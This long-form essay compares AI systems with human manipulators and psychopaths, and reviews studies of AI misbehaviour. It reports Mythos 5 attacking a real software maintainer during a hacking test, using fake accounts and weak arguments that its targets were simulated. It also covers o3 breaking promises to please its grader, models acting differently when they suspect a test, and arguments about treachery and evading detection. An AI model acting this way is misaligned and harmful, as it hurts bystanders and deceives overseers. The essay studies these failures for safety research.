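Fabes and colleagues list five things an AI companion does that make people feel understood: it names their emotion, rephrases what they said, tells them that their reaction makes sense, mentions something from an earlier conversation and matches their way of speaking. Much of this works on almost anyone, like the statements that Forer's students thought described them well. Fabes and colleagues also cite evidence that people rate a model's sympathetic replies more highly than human ones, but rate the replies lower when they learn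 that a machine wrote them.

Training may unintentionally give models this kind of knowledge of how to influence people. Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Fabes and colleagues describe research in which raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A model trained on such choices learns to agree with people. To do that, it only has to pick up what they believe, which they often say outright.

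### Knowing that the target is real

None of this shows what a model does when someone's interests get in the way of its task, but an accident in July 2026 provided some evidence. AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

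In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The pressure was a crude form of influence. It relied on people finding it harder to refuse several others than one, so the model did not need to know why the maintainer had given up evenings to work on the project.

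The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have attacked them only because it mistook them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation, where the model's actions could not reach the internet.

During a long task, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

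With about four edits, the model more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside the limits of the test. But it kept attacking when it continued the task. Even with all 16 edits, it attacked in every run the researchers observed.

They then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. Information about the victim had made no difference, but with this direct prohibition the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. Glover's patients likewise relied on rules from authority figures.

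Some explanations fit the details of the model's behaviour better than the idea that it knew it would hurt someone and didn't care. That idea has a human parallel, since people with more psychopathic traits sometimes choose acts even though they judge them much as others do.

One possible explanation is that the model did not consider the harm while it was working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A model thinks about the maintainer when asked directly, but may not while working on a difficult technical task. This resembles the prison inmates who took the avatar's perspective when asked but otherwise seemed to ignore it. If this explanation is right, the failure lies partly in what the model pays attention to.

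Järviniemi and colleagues favour a related explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued, with poor arguments, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have allowed the model to continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

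Anthropic found the same bias in other incidents involving its models, along with what it calls recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A con man who tells himself that the mark is a fool shows a similar bias. He presumably does it to avoid feeling guilty, but nobody has shown that the model feels guilt. Its bias could come from training that rewarded it for finishing tasks.

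Training may also have taught the model to answer questions about harm well, but in a way that carried over poorly to long technical tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues raise this possibility but can't test it without details of how Anthropic trained the model. The replays were also simulations, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers think this suspicion had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5, but they left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it was too suspicious.

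Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked, even though they answered when asked that doing so would harm real people. For three of the six, the evidence was weaker when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers also built 100 other simulated scenarios in which a model working on a hacking exercise could attack an outsider. They recorded how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code, and what reason it mainly gave when it didn't:

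| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
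| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show why the rates alone can mislead. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5's stated reason was mostly that an attack would be too difficult. A more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each generation, from 0% to 7% to 32%.

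Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. Perhaps they give more weight to the people they might harm, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might not do so otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. Suspicion complicates the other results too. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought there was nobody to harm.

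### Whose preferences does a model follow?

A model that behaves well only when it expects someone to check has learned what its assessors approve of. Researchers have to test separately whether it also cares about what those assessors are trying to protect.

It is hard to tell whether a model aims to help users or only to get a high score, because developers try to make the behaviour that scores well the same as the behaviour users want. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards what users want, models with either aim will behave the same way.

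In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs to test whether it responds more to the wishes of its grader or those of OpenAI's leadership. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, saying that the grader prefers one thing and the leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI system had responded. If each copy then does what it was told the grader prefers, the model is more sensitive to the grader's wishes than to the leadership's.

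In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could complete its task only by using it. The researchers compared an early and a late stage in the training of OpenAI's o3. These percentages show how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
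|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. At the early stage, believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task raised the probability of a broken promise from .24 to .40, roughly doubling the odds (the probability of a broken promise divided by the probability of a kept one). At the late stage, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

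The researchers found a similar trend in morally insignificant matters, such as whether the model put single or double quotation marks in its code. As training went on, the model sided more and more with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, its behaviour changed comparatively little. Two of the four main coding tests showed the trend towards the grader clearly, and the other two gave mixed results.

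To check their method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify it. It mostly could, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, and found them more responsive to the grader than the original models. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in another from 2 to 15.

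The obvious interpretation is that reinforcement learning made the model care more about its score and less about what people wanted. In one transcript, the model from late in training recalled that the leadership regards a broken promise as a serious failure even if the task gets done. This had no effect on what it did. It worked out what the grader would reward, then made the promise and broke it.

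In another transcript, the late model recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but never mentioned the leadership's preference, so it can't have considered that preference and overruled it. If this happened often, later training may have made the grader's wishes easier to recall without changing how much the model cared about anyone else's. The researchers chose both transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them which is more typical.

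A late model might also have learned more from the documents, or reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined both explanations and concluded that neither accounts for the trend. If the late model had learned more from all the documents, we would also expect its behaviour to change more when the documents set users against the leadership. The documents about the grader could still have differed from the others in some unnoticed way.

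Alternatively, the model may have taken the grader's criteria as the definition of its assignment. A student who writes what the examiner wants may still care about readers when there is no exam. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation, and they tested it mainly in coding tasks, where models get a lot of training from graders. They also used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so their results don't describe the model OpenAI released.

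The late model that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91% of the time, more often than either version of the early model. Testing only that version would have given a very misleading impression of these models.

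## Which conclusions carry over from human manipulators to AI?

We can learn little from experiments on today's models about AI systems that don't exist yet. To predict how those systems will behave, people often compare them with human manipulators. They draw three separate conclusions: that an AI could read people well without caring about them, that it could exploit people while knowing very little about what they value, and that an uncaring AI would have the same blind spots as uncaring people.

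The conclusion that a manipulator can read people without caring about them carries over to AI, although the human evidence supports a weaker version of it than people usually have in mind. The conclusion that exploiting people takes little understanding of them holds for an AI that works like a con artist, but may fail for one that has to keep dealing with its victims. The conclusion about manipulators' blind spots mostly doesn't carry over.

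### Reading people without caring about them

A human brain can evidently read people well and not care about them, and one clear example is enough to show that this is possible. On theory-of-mind tests, people with psychopathy score on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation below people without it, so about 40% of them should score above the other group's average. Some of those high scorers exploit others without remorse.

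But nobody has shown that such people can also work out someone's reasons, such as why a widow is leaving her money to her church. Human cases therefore don't show that an AI could understand her as well as a friend does without caring about her, though this may well be possible.

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that facts about other people's thoughts and feelings, like any other facts, don't motivate you unless they bear on something you already want. Suppose you see a man standing in a queue and learn that he wants ice cream, that queueing will get him some, and that nobody minds. You still won't want to join the queue unless you already like ice cream. Hunters and soldiers even work out what their targets want in order to kill them.

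His argument also covers the widow's reasons, since they are facts about the world. Byrnes thinks we find this hard to accept because we rarely take in facts about people neutrally. When we notice that Ahmed looks sad, most of us feel sorry for him straight away, and we can easily mistake that feeling for part of noticing his sadness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds* describes how a mind without that reaction might work. He uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by putting ourselves in their place, and "sympathy" to mean feeling what we think they feel. People rely on empathy, he argues, because a brain is too complicated to figure out from scratch, and each of us has a similar one to use as a model. An AI could build a separate model of a person and keep that model apart from its own goals. It would then see people much as we see a machine with levers,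 and might smile at them only to influence what they do.

Language models learned to predict people from what people write, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that a system doesn't need a human brain to do this. They fit less well with his picture of an AI whose model of people is separate from its own behaviour, because a language model learns to predict kind people and to write kind things from the same text.

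Some writers object that a mind without feelings can't really understand harm. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that we know murder is wrong because we have nervous systems and can feel pain and loss. He thinks an AI could represent suffering in symbols but would never grasp what it means. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025), whose *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* examines the comparison between AI and psychopaths in detail, likewise says that nobody who hasn't felt pain can understand what it means to harm someone.

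Even if they are right, an AI could predict how people behave when they are hurt, which is what a manipulator needs. It could also learn in other ways why people mind being hurt. Nerantzi cites the philosopher Heidi Maibom's argument that empathy isn't the only route to deep moral understanding.

Stewart also compares an AI that imitates empathy to a psychopath, but this comparison weakens his argument. People with psychopathy have nervous systems too, so having one evidently isn't enough to make someone care about other people's suffering. Stewart could reply that their nervous systems respond less strongly. Nerantzi cites a study in which people with psychopathy tolerated more pain than others, and this tolerance was associated with indifference to other people's pain.

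### Why most people aren't ruthless

Few people outside prison have severe psychopathy, but Byrnes gives a good reason not to expect uncaring AIs to be equally rare. Most people care about others because evolution gave them social drives, and an AI has no such drives unless its training supplies them.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes calls the most important of these drives Approval Reward. We feel good when someone who is paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. We feel the same way when we only imagine what our friends would think, so people take pride in following social norms even when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks this drive is very weak in sociopaths. The theory is his own, and he says he hasn't worked out all the details of how the drive operates in the brain.

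Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to produce anything like it. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following rules, which is different from wanting to follow them.

An AI without human drives would also lack some of a psychopath's worse motives. Byrnes suspects that people seek dominance because of a separate social drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths. A machine without that drive might seek power as a means to something else, but it would have no reason to enjoy humiliating anyone.

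On the other hand, an AI would lack some of a psychopath's restraints. USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026) points out that human sociopaths fear the consequences for themselves, while an AI fears neither pain nor death. Threatening to shut it down might still affect what it does, because it can't achieve its goals while switched off. But it could simply learn to avoid detection.

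In ordinary use, language models mostly don't act like sociopaths, and Byrnes attributes this to how they learn. A person can predict what someone else will do without doing it herself. But a language model learns during pretraining to predict the next word of human text, and it writes what it predicts. If people would usually say something kind in a situation, the model will too, even though nobody has rewarded it for kindness.

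Byrnes argues that models also get most of their ability this way, and illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained model 0.1% of the time, and a model that has also had reinforcement learning 30% of the time. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first and last figures, or about 95%.

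But the other 5% also matters, because in those figures the later training turns a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does. Human writing contains plenty of lying and betrayal, so a fairly small amount of training could also turn a model that rarely deceives people into one that often does.

Training a model to be pleasant may not remove this risk. Suppose that, of every 100 patterns of behaviour a model has learned, 60 are always nice, two are nice until betrayal is advantageous, and 38 are rude or incoherent. If raters reward pleasant answers, training will weaken the 38. But the 60 and the two produce the same answers while the raters are watching, so training leaves their ratio at 30 to one. Byrnes expects training that rewards only success at a task to strengthen the treacherous patterns relative to the nice ones, because the treacherous ones include useful ways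 to cheat.

The experiments on o3 only partly fit this. Later training made the model more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted, even when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so the training didn't simply make it more treacherous.

One reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay objects that a model built by imitating humans might keep human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which millions of models are sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years and invent new sciences, as humanity did. Byrnes argues that the models could reliably tell which new ideas were worth keeping only by their results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries.

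The reader answers that people in the box would also judge ideas by their results, but their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. If models have picked up something similar by imitation, perhaps it would protect them too. This is a fair reply, but each new generation of people inherits these instincts, and nothing comparable would renew a model's unless its developers arranged it.

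### How much would an AI need to know?

Con artists can take people's savings without knowing much about what they were saving for, and an AI that used the same methods could too. If it sent a million messages and pursued only the people who replied, its victims would select themselves, as they do for Herley's letter-writer. But con artists can choose whom to cheat and leave once they have the money, while an AI that manages a hospital's staff or advises the same family for 20 years has to deal with whoever is there.

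Suppose an AI's scheme affects 1,000 people and will collapse if any of them becomes suspicious enough to investigate. If the AI has a 1% chance of misjudging each person, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting away with the scheme is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. That chance rises to about 37% if the error rate is 0.1%, and to about 90% if it is 0.01%. By contrast, the absurd letter in the earlier example made a profit even though few of the people who replied paid.

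Real schemes are usually less fragile than this, since people often ignore their suspicions and one complaint may not stop a scheme. The calculation also assumes that the AI needs people's cooperation. A system powerful enough to ignore objections wouldn't have to foresee them. An AI may therefore need to know more about people's values as it comes to depend on more people, then less once it no longer depends on anyone.

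An AI that deals with many people could also manipulate them without knowing their reasons. It could try different approaches on a few thousand of them, see how they react, and use the successful ones on the rest. A con man can learn from experience too, but much more slowly. The AI's method works only if people's reactions stay the same and nobody objects to the trials.

People's reactions change over a long period as their circumstances change. The widow's parish merges with another, her daughter moves back in, and she becomes ill. An AI that knew only which messages she responded to would have to experiment again after each change, and every failed experiment might expose it. If it knew her reasons, it could predict much of what she would do.

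Like a con artist, an AI could also try to control its victim's situation, by keeping her circumstances from changing or discouraging her from talking to anyone who might raise a new question. If her life stays simple enough, a manipulator can get by with a simple idea of what she wants.

### What a language model learns anyway

A language model can know far more about people's values than it would need to manipulate them, because it learns about those values in pretraining, before it has any scheme in which to use that knowledge. We therefore can't infer how much it knows from how much a manipulator would need to know.

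The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this early knowledge could also affect what a model comes to want. His essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic in 2025, contrasts AI training with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model needs to understand honesty and harmlessness from an early stage, so developers can try to build its motives out of those concepts.

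Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can know what honesty means without wanting to be honest, and the same early knowledge could help a model manipulate people. *Success without dignity* suggests that pretraining might give a model the ideas of doing what its supervisor hopes for and of fooling the supervisor. It also suggests that even a basic audit could make fooling the supervisor hard enough for training to discourage it. That seems most plausible for a model no more capable than the people checking its work.

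Unlike a con man's knowledge of values, a model's can also be used by other people. As *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* points out, GPT-4 could already tell people whether an outcome was good or bad. Developers could use such answers to judge what another system does, even if the model giving them cares about nothing. They would have to be sure that the model was answering honestly. A model can also give a good answer about harm and then ignore the harm while working on a task, as Mythos 5 did.

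If an AI learned mainly from rewards, we could better predict what it knows from what it needs to know. Byrnes expects the most dangerous future systems to learn this way, with no pretraining on human text. Such a system would study people to the extent that this helped it achieve its goals. It might still learn a great deal about them if its goals were ambitious, but it would have no particular reason to learn things that didn't help it achieve those goals.

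### Would an AI have a psychopath's blind spots?

People with psychopathy make several kinds of mistake about others, and not all of them come from a lack of concern. One way to tell which ones do is to imagine someone equally uncaring but calm, patient and attentive. If that person wouldn't make a given mistake, a lack of concern isn't its cause, and an uncaring AI needn't make it either.

Impulsiveness does not carry over to an AI that cares only about its goal. People with psychopathy tend to repeat a response after it stops being rewarded, but such an AI would have good reason to drop a response that no longer served its goal.

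The conclusion about cynicism mostly doesn't carry over to AI either. People with dark traits tend to believe that everyone else is selfish, partly because this excuses what they do, and an AI that feels no guilt wouldn't need that excuse. But training can apparently give a model convenient beliefs for other reasons, since Mythos 5 kept finding bad arguments that the maintainer it was attacking wasn't real.

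Inattention is the blind spot most likely to carry over to AI. Noticing things takes effort, and even a calm and patient exploiter would save that effort for what he can use. But inattention would hinder an AI less than it hinders a person. A fraudster who fails to notice that a widow goes quiet when her sister comes up has missed his chance, while an AI that keeps a record of every conversation can go back and look for such moments when it has a use for them.

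The other main difference is that a person with psychopathy has a human brain and can use himself as a guide to other people. He has been hungry, insulted and probably lonely, so he starts out knowing a good deal about what people want. An AI that had to learn all this by observation might know less than he does.

But a manipulator who uses himself as a guide to others also makes mistakes. One sex offender who didn't find fear unpleasant couldn't see why it was so bad for his victims, and people high in the dark factor tend to expect strangers to be like them. An AI with no such feelings would lack this source of error. A language model may have a different bias, towards whatever is typical in its training text. Models have predicted average moral judgments much better than those of particular people, so a model might mistake an unusual person for a typical one.

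Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a prisoner diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". This sounds a lot like how a language model learns about emotions. But Abbott could compare what he read with the emotions he did have, and a model has read far more than he had. The quote is also one man's description of himself in a published book, and may be partly a pose.

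Nerantzi deals with impulsiveness by limiting the comparison to what she calls subclinical psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not erratic or impulsive. She describes both these psychopaths and AI agents as "amoral calculators" who find the best way to reach their goals without moral emotions to distract them.

This makes the comparison closer but leaves much less evidence for it, because most research on severe psychopathy comes from prisons. Nerantzi also describes these people as better at reading others than the evidence suggests. She says psychopathic traits go with weaker affective empathy but not weaker cognitive empathy. The meta-analysis she cites, by Campos and colleagues, found that cognitive empathy was also weaker, though by less than affective empathy.

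Nerantzi acknowledges that AI agents have no proven consciousness and can't choose or reconsider their goals as people can. Consciousness matters a great deal for her main subject, whether AI agents and psychopaths can be morally and criminally responsible, but less for whether they can predict people. The difference in goals matters more here. She calls both self-interested, but an AI agent built the way she describes pursues whatever goal someone has given it, so whether it exploits anyone will depend partly on that goal.

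A person's character is also much more stable than a model's. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology, studies chatbots that take on dark triad personalities. According to USC Dornsife, they need only a little prompting to do this and often become darker than she asked, but prompts to be extremely kind leave them roughly neutral.

If a model playing a callous character misreads someone, the mistake may be part of the portrayal. Researchers testing the model would then learn how it portrays psychopaths, not the limits of its knowledge. So we can't assume that a model that behaves callously has lost any of the knowledge it shows when it behaves well.

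### Does a safe AI have to care?

An uncaring AI could therefore read people well, without most of the weaknesses that hinder human exploiters. One response is to try to make AI care, which Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued for in *Science Robotics* in 2023. They said that work on artificial empathy had focused on recognizing emotions and responding suitably, and that leaving out feeling encourages sociopathic behaviour. Human sociopaths can also learn the right responses, but this does little to stop them from hurting people.

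The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, says that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. As USC Dornsife describes his design, the machine tries to balance internal variables that represent its health. Bad actions would upset that balance and good ones would restore it. Another co-author, Jonas Kaplan, says that rules may not be enough, because a system flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful things nobody anticipated.

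Making a machine vulnerable wouldn't be enough by itself. People with psychopathy are vulnerable too, but they seem to lack a strong connection between other people's pain and their own. The design has to supply that connection, along with a way to determine which actions count as bad. If a detector is used for this, the machine may just learn to avoid setting it off, much as Byrnes's robot learns to want its programmer to see it following rules.

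Carlsmith doubts that a safe AI has to be so human-like. He wants AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or escape their control, and he thinks they could do this without sharing our deepest values. An accountant who won't steal can look after the widow's savings for 30 years without being fond of her, and comparing only the fraudster and the devoted neighbour leaves out people like him.

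This is partly a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would create a world that is worthless to us. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange. But he points out that image classifiers are strange too. They can misclassify doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet they still recognize most new photographs of cats. To be a threat, an AI's strange motives would have to produce dangerous behaviour in situations it actually meets, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to show that they would.

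They could answer that a single mistake by a superintelligence might do harm, unlike a mistake about a cat. Carlsmith agrees that the standard has to be far higher. He also concedes that an AI with an ambitious goal will tend to look for ways around any rule that gets in its way. If someone tells it not to lie to the widow, it may mislead her with carefully chosen true statements. Making the rule more important to the AI won't prevent this, and might make it so afraid of lying that it becomes useless.

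To see that the true statements are also wrong to make, the AI has to know why people object to lying, and it has to act on that knowledge even when doing so gets in the way of its goals. Carlsmith hopes that developers can describe the purpose behind such rules well enough for an AI to apply it to new cases, with other AI systems helping to find the gaps. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident give this hope some support, since a direct prohibition prevented most, but not all, of the attacks. Carlsmith still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems to turn down chances to take power if those systems are smarter than people and have alien drives. If developers have to do so at first, he wants them to move quickly to something safer.
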